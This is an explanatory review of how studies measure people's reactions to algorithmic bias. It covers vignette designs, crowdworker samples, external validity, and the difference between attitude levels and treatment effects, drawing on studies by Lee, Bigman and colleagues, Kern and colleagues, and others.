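# Convenience samples, hypothetical vignettes and interactive designs in studies of reactions to algorithmic bias

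## How are reactions to algorithmic bias measured, and what might not carry over?

An automated system shows algorithmic bias when it systematically produces worse errors or outcomes for some groups of people than for others. One much-discussed case is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) cites it as a system that gave black defendants disproportionately high risk scores. Computer scientists look for such bias by comparing a system's outputs across groups. A separate body of research, mostly from psychology, communication and human-computer interaction, studies whether people think a biased decision is unfair, whom they blame for it, and whether they would put up with it.

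Studies of reactions to algorithmic bias mainly measure perceived fairness, which is how fair a person judges a decision to be, usually on a rating scale. People may be judging the outcome, such as who got the loan (distributive fairness), or how the decision was made, such as which facts counted and whether anyone could reverse it (procedural fairness). Starke and colleagues found that existing studies deal mainly with outcomes, and that the meaning of "procedural" varies between disciplines. Social scientists use it for things like consistency and the chance to have a decision revoked, while some computer scientists mean only the choice of which facts about a person the system takes in. Two studies of "procedural fairness" may therefore have asked about different things. Researchers also ask about trust, anger, blame and legal liability.

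Experiments in this field typically show participants a scenario that involves an algorithmic decision and record their responses, as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes. Such a scenario is a vignette, a short description of an invented situation with details that the researcher varies at random. The participants are usually a convenience sample, recruited because they are easy to reach. They may be students or, very often, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. A probability sample is instead drawn at random, with every member of a population having a known chance of selection. The results of these experiments may not carry over to the wider population, because participants may differ from other people, or to real decisions, because people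 may react differently to a decision that affects them than to one they only read about.

### Two vignettes from the participant's side

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018), MTurk workers who passed an attention check were randomly assigned one of eight short texts. These covered four workplace situations, each with either an algorithm or a human manager in charge. The algorithm versions included a definition explaining that a computer would follow a set of rules and decide without human intervention. In the hiring text, a high-tech company uses an algorithm to review résumés and personal statements from a job search website and pick the top applicants to interview. Alex is one of the thousands of applicants it reviews.

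The story ended there, so participants never learned whether Alex got the interview. They then rated how fair or unfair it was for Alex that the algorithm did the reviewing, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), and could give reasons in a text box. They answered similar questions about trust and how Alex would feel. The survey took 6.2 minutes on average and paid one dollar. Of 321 people who responded in September 2016, Lee kept 228, fewer than thirty readers per text, after removing those who rushed, answered twice, failed attention checks or didn't meet the entry criteria.

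| Scenario | Human manager | Algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Scheduling shifts in a coffee shop | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Screening job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 |
| Evaluating call-centre workers | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

*Mean perceived fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, from Lee.*

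Lee had classified the first two tasks as needing "mechanical" skills and the last two as needing "human" ones, and 21 people in a pilot survey agreed. Lee predicted that participants would see algorithms as fairer than managers in the human tasks, because algorithms leave less room for favouritism, but participants saw them as less fair. They wrote that an algorithm would lack intuition, search for keywords, or misread a tone of voice, whereas they tended to accept a human manager's verdict because judging staff was the manager's job. Responding less favourably to an algorithm than to a human who does the same task is called algorithm aversion, and the hiring and evaluation rows are strong examples of it.

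None of Lee's four vignettes contains algorithmic bias, since nobody in them does worse because of sex, race or age. The ratings measure how people feel about machines judging people in general. Studying how people respond to a machine that discriminates would require a different vignette.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) used a hypothetical vignette based on a case at Amazon. Amazon had developed a program to screen résumés and found that it penalised phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company dropped the program and said it had never used it. In the main experiment, Study 2, American participants on Prolific earned 30 cents for reading about AeonTech, an invented software company that receives many applications from women but hires almost none. An outside audit traces the problem to the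 first stage of hiring, where each application receives between one and five stars and only the best-rated go forward to a committee of executives. Half the participants read that a self-learning AI system called SigmaEvalu8 gave the ratings, and the other half read that an HR specialist did. In both versions, the rater systematically gave women fewer stars than men.

Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how much they agreed with a series of statements. Four were about prejudice, for instance that the rater is sexist or dislikes women. Three were about participants' own anger, outrage and disgust at the discriminatory actions, and the average of these three measured moral outrage. Average moral outrage was 73.4 for the human and 61.1 for the algorithm, a gap that Bigman and colleagues call the algorithmic outrage deficit. They report its size as Cohen's *d*, the difference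 between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers around them. Here that is roughly 12 points divided by 29, or 0.42, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap in outrage to people seeing less prejudice in a machine. Readers rated the human's prejudice at 74.7 and the algorithm's at 59.4, and no reliable gap in outrage remained once the statistical model adjusted for that difference. The researchers acknowledge that other causes could produce this pattern, so in Study 6 they manipulated perceived prejudice directly by telling some readers who had programmed the algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale when the algorithm came from a company known for hostility to women, about the same as for a human discriminator, and 4.96 when it came from an egalitarian company founded by women. The gap between those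 two algorithms (*d* = 0.79) was well over twice the gap between the human and an algorithm of unstated origin (*d* = 0.28), though the researchers concede that part of the larger gap may reflect dislike of a sexist firm.

The team repeated the basic comparison in several groups and with several kinds of discrimination.

| Who answered | Discrimination by | Participants | Outrage gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
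| US, Prolific (Study 2) | Gender | 804 | 0.42 |
| Online panel (Replication A) | Race | 122 | 0.80 |
| Online panel (Replication B) | Age | 241 | 0.34 |
| Online panel (Replication C) | Gender | 241 | 0.46 |
| UK, quasi-representative (Replication D) | Gender | 1,503 | 0.26 |
| Online panel (Replication E) | Race | 240 | 0.39 |
| Norwegian technology workers (Study 5) | Gender | 206 | 0.34 |
| US and Canada, MTurk (Study 6) | Gender | 964, over four conditions | 0.28 |

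*Less outrage at an algorithm than at a human, from Bigman and colleagues. Figures for participants include some whom the team later excluded.*

Eight gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be a coincidence. The size of the effect is less certain, because the smallest sample gave the largest estimate and the largest sample gave the smallest, as expected if the small studies overstate the effect somewhat. In Study 2, the first 240 participants showed no significant difference in outrage (p = .098), and the team then registered and ran a larger sample. The same happened in Study 6. Adding participants after a nonsignificant first result raises the risk of a false positive, although both results remained significant after a correction for repeated testing.

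Whether a human or an algorithm was responsible also affected judgments of liability and praise. In Study 8, which recruited only men, participants read that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 66.6 when a human had done the rating and 49.1 when the algorithm had (*d* = 0.61). In Study 4, a company that hired unusually many women got a positive rating of 50.8 if a human was responsible and 41.9 if an algorithm was. In Study 7, describing the algorithm as humanlike made it seem more prejudiced but did not change outrage.

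All of these people judged harm to somebody else. Bigman and colleagues say that they studied observers unaffected by the discrimination, and that its targets may respond differently.

Lee compares an algorithm with a human with no bias in view, and Bigman and colleagues compare a biased algorithm with a biased human. *Gender and Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) adds a third comparison, between a biased algorithm and an unbiased one. It describes two online experiments with a loan scenario, which also tested whether people whom the bias would favour judge the algorithm more kindly than people whom it would hurt. A claim such as "people are less bothered by algorithms" could come from any of these three comparisons, and its meaning would depend on which one.

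### From a page of text to a real decision

Studies of reactions to algorithmic bias range from written descriptions to field experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to know how people respond to a hiring algorithm that marks women down. She can describe it in a paragraph, as Bigman and colleagues did. She can show a film of an applicant learning of her rejection, so that participants see and hear the applicant but still only watch. She can also use an interactive design, in which participants use a working or simulated system, or receive its judgement, before they respond. For example, participants might enter their own details on a mock recruitment site and get a score from a program that actually marks women down. She can add stakes by reducing the bonus of participants who score low. Finally, she can run a field experiment, which uses random assignment in a setting where people would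 act anyway. An employer might randomly assign its actual applicants to be screened by an algorithm or a person, while the researcher records who withdraws, who complains and who takes the job.

Stakes and realism don't always increase together across these steps. A short written vignette can involve real money if participants' choice between a human judge and an algorithm determines their pay, while an elaborate simulation can involve none. Ethical constraints are also tighter in field experiments, since an employer can hardly assign job applicants to a system it knows to be discriminatory just to see how they react. Field experiments are therefore better suited to comparing algorithms with humans than to comparing biased algorithms with fair ones.

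### Four ways for a finding to stay behind

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds beyond the study that produced it. Methodologists commonly divide it into four parts (people, treatments, outcomes and settings), and a study may do well on one and badly on another. External validity can only be judged for specific people and settings, such as warehouse staff in Poland whose shifts an algorithm now sets, so nobody can say whether Lee's result is externally valid in general.

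Critics of crowdworker studies usually object to who takes part. Lee's participants lived in the United States, were 36 years old on average, and were 79% white. Differences between a sample and the wider population distort the estimated effect only when the traits that bring people into the sample also change how strongly they respond to what the researcher varied. Whether this happens with judgements of algorithms has to be tested.

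The treatments participants receive can differ from what people meet in life. Readers of the AeonTech scenario learn from an external audit that discrimination took place and where it came from, but a rejected applicant rarely gets an audit. Study 2 also varies more than whether the decision-maker is an algorithm or a human, because the algorithm has a product name and a technical description while the human is just "an HR specialist". Some treatments are even further from real life. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) studied how much bias people would trade for accuracy in automated decisions, and the biased systems they described favoured brunettes. Hair colour conveys group preference without involving anyone's race or sex, but it also leaves out the history that makes racial or sexual discrimination an outrage to many people.

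The third part, outcomes, concerns whether ratings on a slider correspond to actions. Someone who rates their anger at 73 out of 100 might complain, join a boycott, sue, or do nothing. Even the liability question in Study 8 asked people who would never sit on the jury how much they agreed with statements about a verdict. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do or feel and what they do or feel when the situation is real. It can arise because people misjudge their own future feelings, or because a bold answer has no consequences for them. Economists have worried about this longest. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) sets out one test, which is to compare the answers with an outside criterion that plausibly reflects true preferences, such as a field experiment or an experiment in which participants' choices have consequences for them.

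Settings are place, time and institutions. In 2016, Lee's participants doubted that a computer could evaluate how one person talks to another, which was reasonable then but may be less convincing to readers in 2026. Differences in setting can also be harder to correct for than differences in people. If a sample contains a few participants over sixty, a researcher can give their answers extra weight until the sample matches the population. But if every participant lives in the United States, there are no answers from Kenya to weight. To apply the results to Kenya, the researcher has to assume that the study measured every difference between the two countries that matters for the response.

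What must carry over from a study depends on how its results will be used. The theory that people forgive machines because machines seem to lack malice predicts that people will react less harshly to a machine's bias than to a person's. For that theory, only the direction of the difference has to hold elsewhere. A regulator who wants to estimate how many complaints to expect needs the size of the effect to hold too.

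### Levels and effects

Studies of algorithmic bias report two kinds of result, frequently in the same paragraph. One is the level of an attitude, such as "Forty per cent of people find this unfair." The other is a treatment effect, the average difference in response caused by a randomly assigned condition, such as "People find this less fair when an algorithm does it." Either can fail to carry over even when the other does carry over.

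A sample of crowdworkers can get average ratings wrong and still give the right effect of using an algorithm. Let *H* be the average rating in the wider population when a human decides and *A* the average when an algorithm does. If crowdworkers rate everything *b* points higher than other people, both averages are too high by *b*, but the effect is right because (*H* + *b*) − (*A* + *b*) = *H* − *A*. The effect can be wrong if crowdworkers differ from other people in how they respond to the algorithm specifically. Suppose half the population rates an algorithm two points lower than a human and the other half rates them the same, so the true average effect is one point. A sample with 80% of the first group will show an effect of 1.6 points. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it makes the comparison fair among the people in the study without making them representative of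 the population.

Lee's table contains both patterns. Perceived fairness is more than two points lower in the coffee shop scenario than in the factory scenario, whether a human or an algorithm decides, largely because participants disliked calling a worker in at a few hours' notice. The gap between human and algorithm barely changes, from 0.31 to 0.35. The two scenarios therefore give similar estimates of the effect, but their fairness levels would lead to opposite conclusions about whether people find algorithmic management fair. Between the factory and the call centre, the human manager's score stays about the same (6.21 and 6.11), while the gap between human and algorithm grows from negligible to very large.

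The samples of Bigman and colleagues show a similar pattern across groups of people. On a seven-point scale, Norwegian technology workers rated their outrage at 6.60 when a human discriminated and 6.16 when an algorithm did. MTurk participants in North America gave ratings of 5.85 and 5.52. The Norwegians were clearly angrier, by 0.75 of a point at the human and 0.64 at the algorithm, but the gap between human and algorithm was similar in the two samples (0.44 and 0.33). The comparison is loose because the Norwegians imagined the discrimination at their own company and the MTurk participants imagined it at Amazon. Still, defenders of convenience samples can use results like this to argue that differences between conditions generalize better than absolute ratings.

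Effects do not always carry over from one sample to another, however. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged by an algorithm than by a human, whereas for women the reduction was smaller and only borderline significant (p = .052). The analysis was exploratory and the difference between the sexes was slight. If the difference is real, the average effect in any study depends on the proportion of men in the sample, which ranged from well under half in Study 2 to 100% in Study 8.

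Study 3 has the oddest numbers. This time participants rated their outrage at the company twice, before and after they learned of the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | Human screens | Algorithm screens |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of discrimination | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| After learning of discrimination | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Increase | 48.7 | 40.9 |

*From Study 3 of Bigman and colleagues; increases calculated from unrounded averages.*

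The company with the algorithm starts out more unpopular because many people already dislike the idea of machine screening. By the end, the two companies' ratings do not differ significantly. Bigman and colleagues count the algorithm's smaller rise in outrage as support for an outrage deficit, while the final ratings suggest no public relations benefit in blaming the software. Both readings are correct, since the first concerns the change in outrage and the second its final level. The team also cautions that "I am outraged by AeonTech's hiring practices" may have meant dislike of automation the first time participants rated it and dislike of sexism the second.

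The direction of the effect may also be fragile. Like the work of Bigman and colleagues, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) suggests that people may underreact to discrimination by algorithms. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, in which people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. The outrage deficit remains better supported, because it comes from a long journal article with many replications, while the sexism finding comes from a conference poster. Bigman worked on both. Even so, the two findings cannot both describe people in general, so something about the participants, the wording or the timing must have reversed the result.

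### How common the standard design is

*The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves, 2023) gives the fullest count of methods. It reviews the proceedings of two computing conferences, CHI (the main venue for research on human-computer interaction) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), and identifies 200 relevant papers containing 283 separate studies. Of these studies, 130 were remote, mostly online surveys and crowdsourced tasks. Another 68 were interview studies, 41 took place in a laboratory and 21 were workshops. Only 23 were field studies, all of them at CHI. The review classified 91.9% of the studies as cross-sectional, meaning that they collected data from participants once, in a session lasting from a few minutes to a couple of hours.

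Crowdworkers took part in 86 studies, under a third of the total, but those studies averaged 500 participants, compared with roughly 40 to 50 for studies of experts, practitioners or the general public. Based on these averages, crowdworkers make up about five in every six participants in the whole collection, so most of the large-sample evidence comes from them. The field studies had a median of 18 participants.

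The samples are even narrower geographically. Van Berkel and colleagues could determine where participants lived in 180 studies, and 97 of these (53.9%) included only United States residents. Two studies had participants from South America and none had participants from Africa. Only 12.4% of studies reported participants' race, which is a weakness in research on fairness.

These counts cover much more than reactions to bias, because the search combined "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm" with any of "fairness", "equity", "trust" and "equality". Many of the studies are about whether people trust a system. The categories record where a study took place, so a remote study did not necessarily use a vignette. A "field study" here is any study of people in the environment of interest, with or without random assignment, so true field experiments must be rarer than the count of 23 suggests.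 The search also did not cover psychology journals, Lee's paper or the paper by Bigman and colleagues.

A second review, from the social sciences, focuses more closely on fairness. In *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2022) cover 58 empirical studies from several disciplines and sort them by whether they examine features of the algorithm, features of the person judging, comparisons between human and algorithmic decisions, or consequences. They also report that the evidence comes almost exclusively from Western democracies. Of the 39 studies in their 2021 preprint, 23 came from the United States. The most common topic in the preprint was criminal justice (eleven studies), followed by work (seven). The literature on public attitudes to AI of every kind is much larger. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews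 251 studies published since 2011, on subjects from healthcare to self-driving cars.

The standard format has changed little. Bosri and colleagues recruited 777 people in the United States through Prolific in the spring and summer of 2025. Each participant read one of four scenarios, about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. They rated how acceptable a human or an automated decision would be and explained the rating in their own words. The study took about fifteen minutes and paid three dollars.

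## Do paid online participants judge algorithms differently from the wider public?

Crowdworkers in the United States tend to be younger, whiter, better educated and more liberal than the population, but this doesn't by itself show that they judge algorithms differently. Few researchers have tested this by asking crowdworkers and a broader sample the same questions about algorithms. The two main comparisons found that both groups rank things in much the same order, with some differences in their ratings. In both studies, a commercial survey firm supplied the broader sample and matched it to the census on traits such as gender. Neither broader sample was a probability sample, so people who would never join a survey panel were probably missing from every group.

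### The same questions put to two samples

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers from the platform Clickworker, and 175 AI practitioners, most of whom answered an open call on Twitter. They dropped everyone who failed more than one attention check, leaving 516, 607 and 140 people respectively for analysis.

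Participants first picked the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability, so fairness came fifth at best. Crowdworkers made similar choices, with safety, performance and privacy at the top, but picked accountability less often. Practitioners picked fairness more often than the other groups did and were less likely than the census-matched sample to pick safety or performance.

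Participants then rated how important particular values were in a concrete case, such as a bank predicting who will repay a loan. Crowdworkers rated fairness slightly lower than the census-matched sample did, by 0.06 against a baseline of 0.81, after adjustment for race, politics and other traits. Practitioners also rated fairness lower, by almost the same amount, although they had been more likely to pick it from the list. The gap between two samples can therefore depend on whether people choose among values or rate them one at a time.

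The samples disagreed most when fairness conflicted with performance. The census-matched sample split almost evenly between the two. Crowdworkers differed significantly from that sample, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Jakesch and colleagues write that crowdworkers were less likely to put performance first, while their regression shows them leaning towards it. This might be because the regression adjusts for demographics and the raw percentages do not. On the other four trade-offs tested, such as privacy against performance, crowdworkers and the census-matched sample did not differ significantly.

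Jakesch and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers' priorities largely match those of the broader sample, which seems right for a question this general. But these priorities may not predict how people react to a specific case of bias, since someone who ranks fairness fifth among twelve values can still be furious about a program that gives women lower scores.

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) came closer to measuring how people judge a particular system. They told participants that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help decide who could be released on bail. Participants rated how fair it was for the program to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. One sample was 196 MTurk workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, and the other was 380 people from the firm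 Survey Sampling International.

| | MTurk | Survey firm | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 32% | 30% |
| Liberal | 57% | 37% | 33% |
| Conservative | 17% | 24% | 29% |
| White | 76% | 71% | 61% |

*Who took part, from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.*

Despite these differences in education and politics, the two samples ranked the ten kinds of information similarly. MTurk workers thought it fairest to use the current charges (6.38 out of 7) and the defendant's own criminal record (6.37), and least fair to use school record or social life (both 2.70). The survey firm's respondents agreed less with one another. The researchers suggest that this group was more varied and so held a wider range of opinions. Careless answering would also reduce agreement, and the researchers consider the MTurk answers higher in quality.

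Participants also rated each kind of information on eight properties that might explain their judgements, including its relevance, its reliability and whether a defendant has any choice about it. A statistical model used those ratings to predict whether a participant would call the use of the information fair, and it was right 88% of the time for MTurk workers and 87% for the survey firm's respondents. The eight properties evidently matter in both samples, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that both give each property the same weight.

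Neither comparison measured the effects that experiments on algorithmic bias usually test, such as how much less outrage people feel when a machine discriminates than when a person does. The closest evidence comes from Bigman and colleagues' outrage experiments, where this gap was smaller in a quasi-representative British sample than among American Prolific participants. The samples differed in both country and sampling method, so either could explain the result.

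### A random sample of Germans

*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) is the best study with a probability sample. It presented vignettes to members of the German Internet Panel, whom the panel's organisers had recruited at random, face to face or by post. In the earlier recruitment rounds, the organisers gave a basic computer to people who had none. This matters for a study of attitudes to algorithms because an ordinary online sample leaves out the people with the least experience of computers.

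The 3,930 respondents each read four short scenarios, one each about banking, employment, prison and services for the unemployed. In each scenario, either an algorithm decided alone, a person decided after an algorithm made a recommendation, or a person decided with information from a computer. Respondents rated how fair it was to decide this way on a four-point scale. They rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions with a human in charge, especially for employment and prison. They rated human decisions made with an algorithm's recommendation about as fair as those made with information from a computer.

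Lee's MTurk workers had also given algorithms much lower ratings for screening job applicants, and Kern and colleagues found an effect in the same direction five years later in a random sample from another country. This is good evidence that algorithm aversion in hiring is not limited to crowdworkers. We can't tell whether it is stronger among crowdworkers, because the two studies used different texts and rating scales, and Kern and colleagues had no crowdworker group for comparison. Their scenarios also contained no discrimination, so the result concerns algorithms in general rather than biased ones.

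The size of the effect varied across respondents, but age and gender explained little of that variation. Device ownership may explain some of it. In the bank and job scenarios, people who owned more digital devices gave higher fairness ratings when a human made the decision. In some scenarios, their ratings also fell further than other people's when an algorithm made the decision instead. If that pattern is general, a sample full of people who are comfortable online could overstate the difference in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions.

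Random sampling doesn't guarantee consistent answers to a loosely worded question, either. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) describes a survey of 958 Dutch adults by Helberger and colleagues (2020), who asked in general terms whether an AI or a human would make the fairer decision. Overall, the Dutch respondents favoured the AI, while the German panel, asked about specific decisions, rated the algorithm less favourably. Country may have contributed to the difference, but people may also judge "an AI" differently from a program that ends somebody's job during their probation.

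### Politics, profession and experience

Education is the most obvious difference between crowdworkers and other Americans, but politics seems to matter more for judgements about algorithms.

Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, returned to the bail scenario with 329 American Prolific participants, of whom 60.5% had a degree. Participants rated how fair it was for the program to use each of eight facts about a defendant, including prior offences, age and race. More conservative participants gave higher ratings. On a seven-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.24 for each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, a difference of nearly one point between the two ends. Age, education, gender and race had no significant association with the average rating.

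Even so, an online sample's political skew needn't distort the average much. On these figures, a sample half a step more liberal than the public would rate the program only about 0.12 points lower.

People of different politics also ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, but they differed more on how far apart the facts were. With each step towards conservatism, the rating for using juvenile misdemeanours rose by 0.41 points and the rating for using gender by only 0.10, so the gap between those two facts was about 1.2 points wider among very conservative participants than among very liberal ones.

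Participants' politics matter more when the algorithm favours a group. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 American Prolific participants, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike, others about one that favoured historically privileged groups, and others about one that favoured groups with a history of suffering discrimination, which the researchers call "affirmative". A control group learned nothing about whom the algorithm favoured.

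Participants of every political leaning approved of the even-handed algorithm and condemned the one that favoured the privileged. In hiring, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm as highly as the even-handed one, whereas conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, white participants rated the affirmative algorithm about as badly as the one that favoured the privileged, while other participants rated it as highly as the even-handed one.

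The average effect of making an algorithm affirmative therefore depends heavily on who is in the sample. The sample matters less for the effect of making it discriminatory, but it still matters. Liberals and conservatives gave the even-handed hiring algorithm similar ratings, but liberals rated the discriminatory one lower, so the penalty for discrimination was larger among liberals. Lima and colleagues' sample leaned slightly liberal. A study whose sample leans further left than the public will tend to overstate how much discrimination lowers the public's opinion of an algorithm.

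Education may also change the size of an effect without changing the average rating. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied MTurk workers' views of an algorithm that awards the "master" qualification. Participants thought the algorithm less fair when it turned them down. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, reviewing the experiment, report that this effect was stronger for women and for people with less education, yet gender and education had no overall association with fairness ratings. A researcher who compares only the average ratings of graduates and non-graduates would miss such a difference.

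The effect of professional training is harder to isolate. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, repeated an earlier study of computing students, this time with 150 law students and young legal professionals on Prolific. In one scenario, two people who differ only in race and loan repayment rate apply for the same $50,000. The system splits the money equally, divides it in proportion to their repayment rates, or gives it all to one of them. The legal group judged the equal split most just, whereas the computing students had preferred the proportional one. Asked who should be held responsible for an unfair hiring system, the legal group most often chose the company using it, while the computing students had chosen the team that built it.

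A different mix of nationality and race, rather than legal training, could have produced at least part of the apparent difference between lawyers and programmers. Of the 150 participants, 66 were South African, and nearly half of the group identified as Black. Black participants rated the equal split more favourably than white participants did, with median agreement that the process was fair at 5 out of 5, against 3 for white participants. Under 30% of the group were working in law in any case.

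### Survey experiments on other subjects

Political scientists have tested much more thoroughly whether convenience samples give the right treatment effects. They repeat national-sample experiments on MTurk with the same texts and questions. The experiments cover subjects including gun control, immigration, free trade and the death penalty, and most measure whether a piece of information or a way of framing an issue changes people's attitudes.

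Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, compared the effects of 20 experiments on MTurk and in national probability samples and found a correlation of 0.75. Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, compared 40 effects from 12 pairs of original studies and MTurk replications and found a correlation of 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original studies, 18 were significant again on MTurk, all in the same direction as in the original.

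Coppock also repeated three of the experiments on a new national sample at about the same time as on MTurk. Across the ten effects in those experiments, the MTurk estimates correlated at 0.96 with the new national estimates, and the new national estimates correlated at 0.85 with those from the original national sample. Ten effects are too few to conclude much from the difference between these correlations, but MTurk did no worse than a second national sample.

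Effects on MTurk could correlate perfectly with the national ones and still differ in size, for example if each were exactly half as large. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, therefore estimated slopes, where 1 means that effects in the two samples match in size. They pooled 27 pairs of studies with 101,745 responses and compared the effects within 16 groups, such as women, graduates and Republicans. The slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.01. The researchers could statistically rule out a slope of 1 only for conservatives, and only narrowly.

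Such different samples could produce such similar effects for two reasons. People of all kinds might respond to these treatments in much the same way, or their responses might differ widely but in ways unrelated to whether they work on MTurk. Coppock and colleagues favour the first explanation because, within each study, the effects for different groups mostly clustered tightly around the average. The groups that responded most strongly in the national sample were usually not the ones that did so on MTurk, which suggests that many of the apparent differences between groups were noise.

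Of 393 comparisons between a group's effect in the national sample and its effect on MTurk, 59 (15%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. So a minority of effects do change with the sample, but none was significant in both samples with opposite signs.

Researchers on algorithmic bias can probably take a fair amount of comfort from this for simple comparisons between a human and an algorithm, where the German panel also points the same way as MTurk, but less for treatments that divide people. Coppock reports that Krupnikov and Levine (2014), who chose treatments that they expected to affect some groups differently from others, found a correlation of only 0.41 between MTurk and a sample from the polling company YouGov. Lima and colleagues showed that an algorithm that favours minorities is a treatment of this kind. The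 replications are also limited because they held the texts, questions and setting constant, and all their participants lived in the United States.

### From group effects to a population effect

The reason why effects can agree when levels don't is easiest to see by dividing the population into groups. The average effect in the population is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the population multiplied by the effect in that group:

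population effect = *p*₁*t*₁ + *p*₂*t*₂ + …

Here *p* is a group's share of the population and *t* is the treatment effect within that group. The effect in a sample follows the same formula, with the sample's shares in place of the population's. The formula does not include the groups' average ratings, so a difference in those averages alone does not bias the estimated effect.

Suppose that 70% of a sample are graduates, compared with 38% of the population. Suppose also that having an algorithm make a decision instead of a human lowers perceived fairness by 0.6 points among graduates and 0.2 points among everyone else. These numbers are invented.

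| | Size of effect | Share of sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 0.6 | 70% | 38% |
| Others | 0.2 | 30% | 62% |
| **Average effect** | | **0.48** | **0.35** |

The sample effect is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the population effect is 0.38 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.35. With two groups, the error equals the difference between their shares in the sample and the population times the difference between their effects, or 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.13. The error would be zero if graduates and others responded equally, or if the sample had the same share of graduates as the population.

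The error in this example is modest even though graduates respond three times as strongly as other people. A sample usually shows the wrong direction only when the groups respond in opposite ways. If the algorithm lowered perceived fairness by 0.6 among graduates but raised it by 0.5 among others, the sample would show a drop of 0.27 while the population showed a rise of 0.08. For most comparisons between humans and algorithms, nobody has found groups that diverge this sharply, but such a divergence is a real possibility with affirmative algorithms.

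Medical researchers have the same problem. *Generalizing Conditional Average Treatment Effects From Nested Randomized Trials to Trial‐Eligible Individuals* describes a trial comparing coronary bypass surgery with drugs, in which the effect on survival depended on whether a patient had already had a heart attack. The average result may not hold for a group in which more or fewer patients have had one.

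### What weighting cannot repair

A researcher who knows the population shares can correct the sample by weighting. In the example, each graduate's answers count for 0.38 ÷ 0.70 = 0.54 of a person and everyone else's for 0.62 ÷ 0.30 = 2.07. The weighted effect is then 0.35, the correct value. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. By the usual approximation, a sample of 1,000 with these weights is only as informative as an unweighted sample of about 670.

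This works only if the non-graduates in the sample respond like non-graduates in general. Non-graduates who do paid tasks online may be more familiar with technology than other non-graduates, and they have certainly had more practice at surveys. Coppock notes that MTurk workers often complete dozens of academic surveys in a week. The census has no figures on either trait, so researchers have no population shares to weight by.

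Weighting can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose that half of non-graduates are at ease with technology and mark an algorithm down by 0.2 points, while the other half are not and mark it down by 0.8. The average effect among non-graduates is 0.5, so the population effect is 0.38 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.54. If an online sample reaches only the non-graduates who are at ease with technology, it will show an effect of 0.2 for non-graduates. The unweighted estimate is 0.48, fairly close to the true effect. Weighting by education lowers it to 0.35, because it gives more influence to non-graduates who differ from those the sample missed.

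A researcher can reduce the problem by measuring familiarity with technology and checking whether it changes the effect. Kern and colleagues did so by counting devices and asking which technical terms people knew. But weighting by such a measure also requires knowing its distribution in the population, which usually means finding a probability survey that asked the same question. Weighting cannot correct for groups that are missing from the sample altogether.

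### The people whom algorithms judge

Critics may object that these studies include very few of the people who matter most, those whom a biased system is likely to harm. The German Internet Panel, for example, is an excellent sample of the general public, but it covers only people aged 16 to 75 in private households. The participants who rated the fairness of using an algorithm to decide on early release therefore included no one who was in prison at the time.

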